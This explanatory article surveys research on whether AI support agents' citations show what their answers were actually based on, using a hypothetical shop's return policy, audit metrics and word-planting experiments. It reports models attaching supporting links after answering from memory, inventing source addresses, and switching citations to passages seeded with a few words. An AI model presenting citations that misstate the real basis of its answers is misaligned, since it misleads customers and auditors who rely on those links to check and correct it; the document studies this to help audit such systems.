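# Do the Citations of AI Support Agents Show What Their Answers Were Based On?

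## What a support agent's citation claims, and when it is true

A support agent is a language-model system that answers customers' questions or decides their requests, using a company's documents, records and tools. Many of these agents link their responses to a help article or a policy clause. The link lets the customer check the response, and it also suggests that the response was based on the linked passage. That suggestion can be false even when the passage supports the response. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) separates the claim that a passage supports a statement from the claim that the passage produced it.

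A hypothetical shop accepts returned electronics within 21 days of delivery, while the common rule elsewhere is 30 days. The shop publishes its 21-day limit in a help article on returning electronics. A customer asks the shop's support agent how long she has to return a pair of headphones.

### From the question to the handover

The agent first prepares the question. At this stage Fin, a support agent from the software company Intercom, checks whether the message is safe and relevant, refines it to make it easier for the model to interpret, and looks for an automated workflow or custom answer that already covers the case. The agent then searches the knowledge base, which contains the company's help articles, policies and service rules. Fin also searches resolved conversations and connected systems. The software puts the best matches, called the retrieved passages, in the model's input, along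 with the customer's message, the earlier conversation and the company's standing instructions (the system prompt). The model uses all of this to write its answer: 21 days from delivery. Engineers call this process retrieval-augmented generation.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), whose definitions several later studies adopt, describes systems that write the answer first and then search for a document to support it. A citation added this way cannot show how the answer was produced. In other systems, the model has the retrieved passages in its input and writes the answer and citation together. The citation may then show what the answer was based on, but this is not guaranteed. The customer sees the same sort of link in both cases. Intercom explains that Fin puts its source links inline with the answer in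 chat.

When the agent cannot settle a case, or is not allowed to, it passes the case to a person, which is called handover or escalation. Intercom lists escalation among the things Fin can do, along with answering from content and running a procedure. The person who takes over will probably start from what the agent has already told the customer, including the link.

### What can lie behind the answer

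By the time the model writes a number of days, its input holds a good deal more than the article it is about to cite, and its training adds to that. For the headphones, the answer could rest on any of these, or on several at once:

- the cited passage, here the electronics article with its 21-day limit;
- another retrieved passage, such as the terms of sale or an old conversation in which a member of staff told someone "21 days";
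- the system prompt, if the shop has written the limit into its standing instructions;
- a customer record, which may hold the delivery date, a membership with a longer return period, or a note about frequent returns;
- the conversation, for instance the customer's own remark that she has 30 days;
- model memory, which is what the model learned in training and can state without any document. That might be the general custom of 30 days, or an old public version of this shop's policy.

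A citation may show none of the last four. Intercom notes that the guidance a company writes for Fin doesn't affect which content the search returns but does help shape the answer, so an answer can be based partly on an instruction while linking only to an article. Uncited passages can also influence an answer. In a case study on encyclopedia questions, *ProvenAI* (2026) describes citations that passed an audit despite such influence, and calls this the "citation-influence gap".

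The difference between 21 and 30 days helps to tell some of these bases apart. If the agent answers "30 days", it did not get the figure from the electronics article. If it answers "21 days", it did not rely on the general custom, but it could still have relied on the old public policy.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful citation. The source must be among the documents retrieved as context, it must support the claim, and it must have causally affected the claim. A citation that meets the support condition is correct, even if the source had no effect on the claim. The first version of their paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), applied the tests of support and causation to the generated statement, while the published version applies them to the claim the statement expresses. This change is useful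 because the text a citation is attached to is often very short. For example, "21 days" might match a sentence about how long refunds take, but the claim that this shop takes back electronics within 21 days of delivery does not.

In the good case, the model takes the limit from the electronics article, answers "21 days" and cites the article, so the citation is correct and faithful.

Suppose the model instead takes "21 days" from memory, because the shop's policy page was in its training data, and cites the same article. The customer sees identical text and an identical link. The citation is still correct, but it is unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe how a model that already has the answer can write it down, scan the passages and attach one that fits. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and in their tests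 one commercial model cited doctored passages in up to 57% of cases. The name implies that the answer comes first and the citation second, which may be too simple. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internals of one open model with 8 billion parameters and found that the decision to add a citation relied heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name occurring in both document and question. They conclude that citing can run in parallel to answering. They located the mechanism using short single-fact questions and one document at a time. When they strengthened the same components on 6,808 questions that draw on several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the required documents rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%. The same mechanism could operate in support agents, but the finding doesn't show how common it is.

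A source can also influence an answer without supporting the claim it is cited for. Suppose a second help article lists headphones among the shop's electronics, and the model therefore applies the 21-day limit. If the agent cites only that list, the customer won't find the return period there. Wallat and colleagues treat this as a separate scenario, a citation of related context. It isn't faithful under their definition, which requires the source to support the claim, but an auditor would still learn from it part of how the model reached its answer.

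In the worst case, the cited article neither supports the answer nor influenced it. For example, the model might answer "30 days" because that period is customary, then cite the electronics article, which contradicts it. Or it might answer "21 days" from memory and cite the article on refunds because the number 21 happens to appear there.

An answer can be wrong even when its citation is correct and entirely faithful. This can happen, for example, if the shop changed its limit last week and forgot to update the article the agent cites.

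Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) draw a similar, older distinction in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. They call an attribution corroborative if the source backs the output, and contributive if the source influenced the model in producing it. Corroboration does not depend on the model, so the electronics article backs "21 days" no matter who wrote the words. Contribution in their sense concerns training data. It is how much the source mattered to the output, judged by comparing the model with a counterfactual one trained without that source. Abbas and colleagues apply the terms to retrieved passages. In the original sense, though, the contributors to a mistaken "30 days" would be other shops' web pages, which a link to the shop's own help centre could not reveal.

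### When the article and the memory agree

Suppose the 21-day limit has been on the shop's public website for years and the model has memorised it. The search also returns the article. Either the model's memory or the article would have been enough to produce "21 days".

The usual test for a cause is to remove it and see whether the effect disappears. The model still answers "21 days" from memory without the article, and would do so from the article without the memory, if that could be erased. The test therefore wrongly implies that neither caused the answer. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this problem with a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time and either rock would have shattered it. The paper distinguishes this from preemption, where Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the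 bottle only if hers hadn't. Similarly, the agent's memory and the article may both contribute to the answer, or one may produce it while the other is only a backup.

Wallat and colleagues infer from the definition of faithfulness that, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either produce a different statement or arrive at the same statement differently, for example by falling back on memory. So an unchanged answer does not prove that the original citation was unfaithful. The fallback happens inside the model, and Wallat and colleagues consider current techniques insufficient to test for it directly.

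Philosophers have long disagreed about a similar question for human beliefs: what it takes to hold a belief for a reason, rather than just have a good reason for it. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Marshall Swain's theory, on which a belief is based on two reasons when each was a sufficient cause. The theory also counts a reason that did not cause the belief but would have if the actual reason had been missing. That extension seems far too generous for support agents, since it would make many post-rationalized citations faithful just because the article could have produced the answer. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes a stricter view, on which a belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or abandon the belief on losing that reason. On that view, if the agent would keep its answer after losing either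 the article or the memory alone, the answer is based on neither.

Perhaps influence comes in degrees. Mueller points out that several causes of one effect in a neural network often add up, so that each makes a measurable difference. The article might then raise the model's probability of writing "21" even though the final answer stays the same. But Abbas and colleagues found that probabilities help little in telling whether a claim came from a passage or from memory. A model is already confident of what it has memorised, so a supporting passage adds little, and once the passage is in the input, memorised and passage-derived claims look alike. Having a fact in memory also doesn't prove that the model used it. The researchers examined 220 claims that one open model with about 7 billion parameters could produce without any passage. When they changed the fact in the passage, the model followed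 the passage for 191 of those claims. This shows which source the model follows when the two conflict, but not which one produced the answer when they agreed. Research on models' internals has a similar gap. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) reports that earlier studies found internal representations that can steer the choice, but did not establish that an unedited model uses them to choose.

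There may be no fact about "the real basis" of a single answer of this kind. A better question is whether the agent's answers follow the article when it changes. The shop can test this, and needs to know it anyway.

The puzzle arises when the model's memory and the cited passage agree, and how often that happens depends on the company. The two routinely agree on facts such as capital cities, but a small shop's 21-day limit may not appear in any training data. If a shop's rule matches the customary 30 days, its agent could ignore the article for years before anyone noticed.

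### What an unfaithful citation costs, and whom

A citation that doesn't show what an answer was based on first misleads whoever audits the answer. Suppose a customer asks on day 25 to return a camera. The agent refuses and cites the 21-day limit, but it would have accepted the return without the note on her record about frequent returns. The auditor opens the cited article, sees that it supports the refusal and closes the file. The agent accepts a camera on day 25 from another customer, who has no such note. Neither citation gives the auditor any reason to compare the two cases.

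Repairs can go wrong in the same way. Intercom advises support teams to find out which sources Fin used for an answer, then update that content or write a snippet, a short text that only the agent can draw on. But the list it directs them to contains up to ten items that Fin found relevant, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it used. Intercom says edits to public Intercom articles take effect in Fin immediately, so the corrected text is available for the next question, but the model may not follow it. If the shop cuts its limit from 21 days to 14 and updates the article, an agent that relied on the article should change its answer, but one that answered from memory may still say "21 days".

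The risk is greater when the model remembers the old fact more strongly. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that, across five models, each unit increase in the logarithm of a fact's popularity lowered the odds of following a conflicting text by 31 to 40%. A Llama model followed the text in about 85% of cases where its memory was weak and in 54% where it was strong. These figures apply when the model's memory is explicitly brought into the conversation, for instance because it has already given its trained answer. A support chat in which the agent wrote "30 days" two messages ago fits that description fairly well. Return policies have no popularity score, but the 30-day custom is surely more popular than one shop's exception. In such a case, a correct citation doesn't show the shop what to fix. More generally, Worledge and colleagues argue that corroborating sources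 do little to explain why a model produced an output, and so offer limited help in correcting it.

The customer with the headphones may not care about any of this. She wants to know how long she has and to have something she can hold the shop to, and a correct link gives her both. A human clerk who knows the limit by heart and looks up the clause only to show it to her has post-rationalized in the strict sense, and nobody would object. Wallat and colleagues argue that an answer from model memory should carry no citation, or should name "model memory" as its source. Either would leave this customer worse off, because she would lose the one thing she can check.

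Abbas and colleagues object that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce. That seems too strong for company policies. The shop's current published policy largely determines the return period, whereas an encyclopedia article is only evidence of what Germany's capital is. If that policy gives 21 days and covers headphones, the answer is right however the model produced it.

Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer who believes, because of a card reading, that his client is innocent, and who then finds a sound argument for it that would never have convinced him on its own. Lehrer held that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Whoever is right, a juror who follows the argument has a good reason of her own to believe the client is innocent. A customer who reads the cited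 article is in the same position as the juror. If she doesn't read it, she is relying on the agent, so whether its answers follow the shop's rules matters to her too.

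## Checking whether the cited text supports the answer

A customer can check a reply by comparing it with the linked article. Researchers do the same on a larger scale to test whether citations are correct. They collect finished answers, fetch the cited sources and judge whether each source supports the statement attached to it. Van Dort and Heuss describe this approach as the most common one. Most of these checks cover web search and long research reports, so their numbers apply only loosely to customer support, but a company can use the same method on its own agent.

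### From a reply to a verdict

The auditor first splits the answer into claims, usually one per sentence, and should leave out greetings and apologies, since they need no source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to decide which sentences need a citation.

Each claim then has to be paired with its citation. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) does this with a program that reads the formatting of the text. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. People often cite that way, but many support replies end with a single link, which under this rule would have to support everything above it. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a judging model to extract pairs of statements and web addresses, and counts statements that repeat the same fact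 from the same page only once.

Next the auditor confirms that the source exists. On the open web this means trying to load the page, while a company can look up the article in its own knowledge base. A company can also check quotations. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) describes a customer-support system whose code rejects any quotation that does not match the cited article word for word, apart from differences in spacing and punctuation style. This check stops the agent from inventing quotations, but a genuine quotation can still be about a different subject from the answer, such as the time limit for repairs.

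The last step is to judge whether the source supports the claim, and there are three common ways to do it. An entailment classifier, a fairly small model trained on pairs of texts, estimates whether the source implies the claim. A judging model is a general language model that reads both texts and follows written instructions to reach a verdict. Human assessors are slower and cost more, and researchers often use them to check the other two methods. A clause can also support a sentence in general without applying to the customer's case. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) scores applicability separately for Chinese legal reports.

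### Citation precision and citation recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a source that have citations supporting them. Suppose the shop's agent sends the headphones customer four sentences:

| Sentence in the reply | Linked article | Content of the article | Support? |
|---|---|---|---|
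| You can return the headphones within 21 days of delivery. | Returning electronics | 21 days from delivery | Yes |
| We will refund you within five working days of receiving them. | Refunds | Five working days from receipt | Yes |
| Return postage is free. | Returning electronics | The customer pays the postage | No |
| You don't need the original box. | None | None | No |

Two of the three citations support their sentence, so precision is 2/3, or 67%. Two of the four sentences have a supporting citation, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. If the agent dropped the link from the postage sentence, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 50%, but the customer would still read a false promise of free postage. A company that tracks only precision therefore rewards its agent for citing less. Neither number measures whether the sentences are true, since the uncited sentence about the box may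 well be right.

Some audits give credit for partial support. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), which reports on a shared evaluation for research teams, gives a partly supporting source half a point. If the promise of five working days in the refunds article covered only card payments, the second sentence would earn half a point. Precision would fall to 1.5/3, or 50%, and recall to 1.5/4, or 37.5%.

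Claims that combine sources are harder to score. If the agent writes "You have until 24 June", the claim depends on both the returns article and the delivery date in the customer's record, and neither supports it alone. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) points out that scoring citations one at a time can understate accuracy in such cases. An auditor would have to judge the sources together, and would need access to customer records.

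The names of these measures vary. *DeepTRACE* (2025) uses "citation thoroughness" for the number of accurate citations in an answer divided by the number of accurate citations it could have included. In its worked example, an answer has four of ten possible accurate citations. High thoroughness seems a poor target for a support agent, because no customer needs a link to every article that repeats the 21-day limit. *ResearcherBench* (2025) uses "faithfulness score" for the share of cited claims that their sources support. This score does not measure whether the source influenced the claim.

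### How reliable the judges are

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o's support grades with those of human assessors across 45 submissions and 36 topics. The grades matched exactly in 56% of cases when the humans worked from scratch, and in 72% when they edited existing grades. Most disagreements were about partial support. A second human who re-examined disputed cases agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the first human, so the disagreements were not all GPT-4o's mistakes. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judging models agreed with human annotators on 80 to 95% of claims.

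The text a judge is given can matter as much as the choice of judge. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) reports that the study's software had cut short the passages for 128 of 132 cited claims from one system. Repeating the scoring with full passages changed 57 of the 132 verdicts. A second run on the shortened passages changed only 19, so chance variation explains only part of the difference. Help articles often put exceptions near the end, where a cut would remove them.

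*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a majority vote among judges with different thresholds is not tied to any fixed standard. Rather than add more judges, a company would do better to have staff grade a sample of real replies and test the judge against those grades.

A separate check can help even when the same model does it. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examined three models' claims that a published paper closely matched a proposed research question. The models made 138 wrong claims about questions that differed more from published work. When asked to check each paper separately, they rejected 120 of these, and they kept 230 of 245 correct claims about questions that differed less. A support agent could run a similar check before it sends a reply, though this would delay the reply somewhat.

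### How support became the standard measure

This kind of check is older than today's research agents. Hannah Rashkin and colleagues formalised it as "attributable to identified sources", and Bernd Bohnet and colleagues introduced an automatic version that uses an entailment classifier. In 2023 Tianyu Gao and colleagues published ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations. Abbas and colleagues call its protocol the de facto standard.

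Early studies found that citations often failed to fully support the answers. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, report that even the best models in the ALCE study lacked complete citation support half the time. They also cite a 2023 audit of generative search engines by Nelson Liu and colleagues, in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences.

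### What the 2026 audits found

Deep-research agents search the web many times and write long reports with citations. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as deep-research agents, using 130 research questions. They checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of citations led to a page on the right topic. Factual support was lower, ranging from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models did not reliably score higher. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 54%.

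Checking that a cited source is on topic is a weak test, because a relevant source can still contradict the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, with a link to a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The postage sentence in the shop's reply has the same problem.

The factual scores of Onweller and colleagues should be read with care, though, because their judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, if the page did not mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. The rule that also applies a citation to earlier sentences probably adds some failures.

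Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, factual support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while links and relevance showed no similar drop. They suspect information overload, but longer searches may also lead to reports with more difficult claims. The result is mildly encouraging for support agents that search once or twice and write four sentences, but the study did not cover agents that cite a company's internal documents.

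Rao and colleagues checked only whether the cited pages exist. When an address failed to load, they searched for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the page as real but gone if the archive held a copy, and the address as invented if it did not. Across ten models and agents, 5 to 18% of addresses failed to load and 3 to 13% were invented by this definition. They call their estimates lower bounds, but real pages that the archive never saved also raise the share counted as invented.

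Knowing whether a failed link is dead or invented helps developers choose a fix. Dead links call for a fresher search index, while invented ones suggest that the model is writing addresses it never visited. Google's deep-research agent had the highest rate of invented addresses, at 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, and most of its failed links led to pages that had once existed. Rao and colleagues also gave three models a link-checking tool and let them correct their own answers. Dead and invented addresses made up 0.5 to 2.4% of the links in the final answers, although the tool could not classify another 10 to 20%.

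Newer agents may invent fewer references. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) had seven deep-research agents search older papers for measurements of how a heart protein binds calcium. Five of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, invented no references in five runs each, but Opus 4.8 reached only 39.9% accuracy on the measurements. A support agent that can link only to articles in its knowledge base shouldn't invent addresses. It is more likely to link to an article that the shop has since deleted or one that doesn't support the reply.

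### Finding the component that made the error

A research agent is often several agents working together. In the open-source systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report. A citation can go wrong at any of these steps. In a support system built this way, a component that summarises the returns article might drop an exception for opened earphones, and the final reply would then contradict the article it links to.

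For each faulty sentence in a report, Hirsch and colleagues' method starts with the component that wrote it and compares the sentence with that component's inputs. If the inputs do not support the sentence, the component made it up. If they do, the method checks whether the supporting inputs carried citations and whether the component passed those citations on. If it finds no error, it moves back to the component that supplied the text and repeats the test. On a sample of 50 sentences, its verdicts matched human labels 76% of the time.

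Citation recall on 20 tasks was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. In AI-Q, the orchestrator caused 84.7% of the errors in final reports, but it made mistakes in only 31% of its sampled sentences, compared with 71% for the researcher component. These figures can differ so much because not everything a component writes ends up in the report. A company that tests each component of its agent separately could therefore easily fix the wrong one first.

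Hirsch and colleagues then told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without citations. On 50 tasks, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% and precision from 87.6% to 91.0%. The standard errors for recall were between 3 and 4 points, so the improvement is plausible but not well established. The gap between precision and recall is much clearer. Most citations were good, but about a third of the sentences that needed support lacked it.

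### The 78 to 94% figure

In the original results of Du and colleagues on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 39.4% to 94.0% across 16 systems. The four deep-research agents scored between 78.0% and 90.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a search tool, which is not a deep-research agent, scored 94.0%, and three of Perplexity's search models scored 74.4%, 48.7% and 39.4%. Rao and colleagues give the range across systems as 78 to 94%, which excludes the scores of those three Perplexity models.

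Papernotes' *DeepResearch Bench*, a summary of the later conference version, lists citation scores from 32.9% to 93.7%. LangChain's open-source agent running on GPT-5 had the lowest citation score but the highest score on the list for report quality.

These figures don't show that citations have got worse since Onweller and colleagues reported 39 to 77%, because the two studies used different models, judges and rules for pairing claims with sources. Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable over time. In May 2026, the benchmark's maintainers announced on its code page, *DeepResearch Bench* by Ayanami0730, that GPT-5.4-mini would replace an older Gemini model as the judge of citations.

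### Why finished texts cannot settle what the agent used

An audit of the shop's replies could find useful faults, such as a dead link, an article on the wrong subject, or an answer of "30 days" that cites an article giving 21. But the reply, links and articles can be identical whether the agent took the 21-day limit from the article or from model memory, so auditors who see only these can't tell which it used. Neither a better judge nor a larger sample would help. An agent could have perfect precision over 10,000 replies without ever using the articles it cited.

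The wording of a reply can still be a clue to its source. If the reply repeats an odd phrase or a typo from the help article, the wording very probably comes from that article. But the same phrase may also appear in the terms of sale, or in an old public copy of the article that was in the training data.

The method of Hirsch and colleagues comes closer to tracing an answer's origin, but it has the same limit. Its test for one error type, "uncited input reliance", checks for support in the input and can't show which passages the agent used. A judging model collects every passage in a component's input that supports the sentence. The method then removes the uncited passages and checks whether the rest are still enough. Suppose the system prompt and the help article both give 21 days, and the agent used only the prompt but cited the article. The sentence would pass because the article also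 supports it.

Post-rationalization, or finding links after the answer is written, can also produce high precision, because it picks links that support the answer, and that support is what the audit measures. Abbas and colleagues found that entailment checks were no better than chance at spotting answers that came from memory. If the shop improved only its after-the-fact search for links, its citation precision would rise, but its answers would still be based on the same things.

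## Experiments that move words or layout without changing the facts

Researchers who control an agent's input can change it and run the agent again, which auditors of finished replies cannot do. In the mildest changes, researchers have kept the relevant facts the same but copied a few words from an answer into an unrelated passage, turned paragraphs into lists or swapped the order of documents. If the answer then stays the same but the citation moves, the citation depends at least partly on something other than the facts in the source.

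### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues first described their planting test in December 2024. They reasoned that adding irrelevant documents to a model's input should not change a faithful citation, provided the answer stays the same. To test this, a researcher gets an answer with citations, then copies a few words of the answer to the end of a passage that does not support it. She asks the question again with the altered passage in the input and checks whether the model now cites that passage.

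In one example, Khan and Bhuyan asked Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman television episode called "Christmas with the Joker", which mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. They added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of that summary and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the input and supported the answer.

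The shop could try this with its own agent by adding "within 21 days of delivery" to the end of its article on gift cards. If the agent still gives the headphones customer the right period but now links to the gift card article, the added words have changed the citation. The shallow cues that van Dort and Heuss found behind another open model's citations might explain this.

### The first results, on Command R+

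Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They used 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of questions from real users, and gave the model five Wikipedia passages for each. Command R+ marks the exact words that each citation covers. The marked text was usually short, so the planted text was often little more than a name.

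In one case the question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The researchers added the name "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model answered correctly and cited three passages for the name, including the one about Nixon.

| Passage that received the words | Tests | Answers that kept the original statement | Of these, answers that cited the planted passage |
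|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Passage the model judged relevant but did not cite | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Passage the model cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages exclude every test in which the new answer no longer contained the original statement. These tests are left out because the condition being tested applies only when the answer stays the same, but excluding them also raises the percentages. The 273 citations are 39% of all 702 tests on relevant but uncited passages.

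In 57% of the tests that Wallat and colleagues kept, a passage that the model had previously left uncited gained a citation once it contained a few words of the answer. They summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the experiment didn't measure the share of the model's ordinary citations that are unfaithful, which could be higher or lower.

### What happens without the planted words

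Some of these citations might have appeared even if nobody had planted anything. Khan and Bhuyan therefore run a control with the planted words taken out, and subtract its result:

Effect of planting = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

For relevant but uncited passages, they could work out in advance that the control is zero. Removing the planted words restores the original input exactly. Their models always choose the most probable next token, so the same input produces the same answer, and that answer did not cite the passage for this claim. They checked 10,720 records from the two versions of the test that only add words and found six exceptions, all in answers that repeated a sentence.

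The random version needed new runs because it changes both the passage and the words. Without planted words, the models cited the foreign passage in 17 of 7,625 records.

For passages already cited for another statement, the control rate depends on which citations the researcher counts. If she counts citations anywhere in the answer, the control rate is 100%, because Khan and Bhuyan chose passages that the original answer already cited. So although Qwen2.5-7B cited the planted passage in 558 of 623 cases (90%) on one question set, that high rate is not by itself evidence of post-rationalization. If she counts only citations attached to the sentence the planted words came from, the control rate is almost zero. On that measure, planting raised the citation rate by 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points across the four question sets, though only one set had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

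The 55% from Command R+ can't be dismissed as the same artefact, because Wallat and colleagues counted citations for the same statement, whereas the 100% control result comes from the looser count. However, they did not repeat the original input with nothing planted, so their result doesn't show how much Command R+'s citations vary by chance. Such a repeat would have been useful because 30 to 37% of the new answers lost the original statement, which Wallat and colleagues suspect is partly due to the instability of text generation.

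### Qwen2.5-7B and three trained search agents

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to find correct answers makes its citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Training rewarded Search-R1 and ReSearch when the final answer matched a reference answer. It rewarded R-Search for this and also for steps in its search. It did not reward any of the three for citing the passage it had used.

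All four models received the same five passages per question, could not search for more, and had to end each sentence with exactly one citation. Khan and Bhuyan took the four consecutive words with the most letters from a sentence and planted them in a passage. They then found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original and checked its citation. The table gives the share of sentences whose citation moved to the passage with the planted words, when that passage was relevant but had not been cited. In the control, this share was zero throughout.

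| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan say that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate is close to that on Natural Questions and HAGRID, but about one in eleven on QAMPARI. The combined count for the three sets is 145 of 1,123 sentences, or about one in eight.

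The much lower rate on RAGTruth may be more relevant to support agents, whose help articles are also web text. But RAGTruth's answers are also longer, and Khan and Bhuyan can't say which difference explains the lower rate. They advise against treating a rate from one collection of documents as a property of the model, so neither the 2.9% nor the 14.0% can be used to predict the rate for the shop's agent.

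None of the agents did detectably better than Qwen2.5-7B. Khan and Bhuyan estimate that their samples gave them an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 7 percentage points. That rules out a large improvement on Natural Questions, where 7 points would halve the rate, but they might not have detected it if training had removed a quarter of these citations. On RAGTruth, the rate started at only 2.9%, so it could not have fallen by 7 points. Their claim that rewarding correct answers "buys nothing" is therefore too strong, though nothing in the results suggests that it helps.

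R-Search scored worse than Qwen2.5-7B on all four sets. The difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 points (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8). It was not significant on any set when the researchers planted the words in random passages or when they counted citations anywhere in the answer.

The comparison also put the agents in an unfamiliar situation, because their developers had trained them to search over several turns and here they had to answer at once from passages they had not chosen. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-7B. An agent that can look for better evidence might cite differently. The agents also had extra training on search data, so the study can't separate the effect of that data from that of the rewards. Still, a company that trains its support agent by rewarding only correct answers has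 no reason to expect faithful citations.

### Why 57% and 14% are not comparable

Both figures come from Natural Questions and from passages that the model had retrieved but not cited. The difference between them doesn't show that the original study overstated the problem fourfold, or that newer models are better. The new control doesn't explain the difference either, since it is zero for these passages in Khan and Bhuyan's study.

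The models differ in size and training, and also in how many sources they could cite. Command R+ could cite several passages for the same words, and often did, so the planted passage only had to be added to the list, as the one about Nixon was. Qwen2.5-7B could cite only one passage per sentence, so it could cite the planted passage only in place of the original. This difference in citation limits could by itself account for much of the gap.

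The two studies also planted different words. Wallat and colleagues used the words that Command R+ had marked as needing a source, which were often the answer. Khan and Bhuyan chose words by counting letters, so the words they planted might not include the answer. In the shop's reply, the first method might plant "21 days" and the second "can return the headphones".

The studies' percentages also have different denominators, because Wallat and colleagues dropped answers that had lost the original statement, while Khan and Bhuyan kept every record. Both choices are defensible. Khan and Bhuyan object to the filter because the four words came back in 60 to 74% of answers even with nothing planted, so their return does not show that the planting had any effect. But Wallat and colleagues used the filter for a different purpose, to compare citations for the same statement.

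Finally, the two studies measure slightly different outcomes. In one, the outcome is a citation on the same short statement, and in the other, it is a citation on the best-matching sentence, whose wording may have changed. Comparing the two models would require running both through the same version of the test.

### Post-rationalization or obedience?

Khan and Bhuyan told their models to answer using only the numbered passages. After planting, the altered passage contains the words of the answer, so a model that cites it could be following instructions. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this explanation and say they have not checked by hand how often it applies.

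The strength of the objection depends on what the altered passage now contains. Adding "Carl Weathers" to the end of the text about Nixon doesn't tell a reader who played Apollo Creed. The Batman summary is less clear-cut because it is about the Joker and now ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", which a hasty reader could easily complete. It still contains nothing about the film, but citing it is no longer absurd. The problem may be worse when the altered passage comes from the same article as the cited one. For 186 of the 499 Natural Questions items, all five of Khan and Bhuyan's passages came from a single document.

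As a check, Wallat and colleagues took the cases in which Command R+ had cited a planted passage and gave the model only that passage. It produced the original statement in 14 to 21% of cases, depending on the type of passage, compared with at least 30% when it was given all the documents it had originally cited. They conclude that most planted passages do not contain the claim. That seems right, but the check is weaker than they had hoped. They expected a figure near zero, yet the model produced the statement about a third to a half as often with the planted passage as with the original documents. It may have remembered the answer or taken the planted name as a hint.

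Even if a model is plainly matching words, the test shows this only for the second answer. Qwen2.5-7B may well have used the Ledger article for its first answer, so the later switch shows that a few words can change a citation but doesn't prove that the first citation was unfaithful. An unchanged citation doesn't prove that the model used the source either, because a model could answer from memory every time and keep citing the article that best matches its answer. Wallat and colleagues also note that their test assumes the added text does not change where the model gets its answer, which they could not verify from outside the model.

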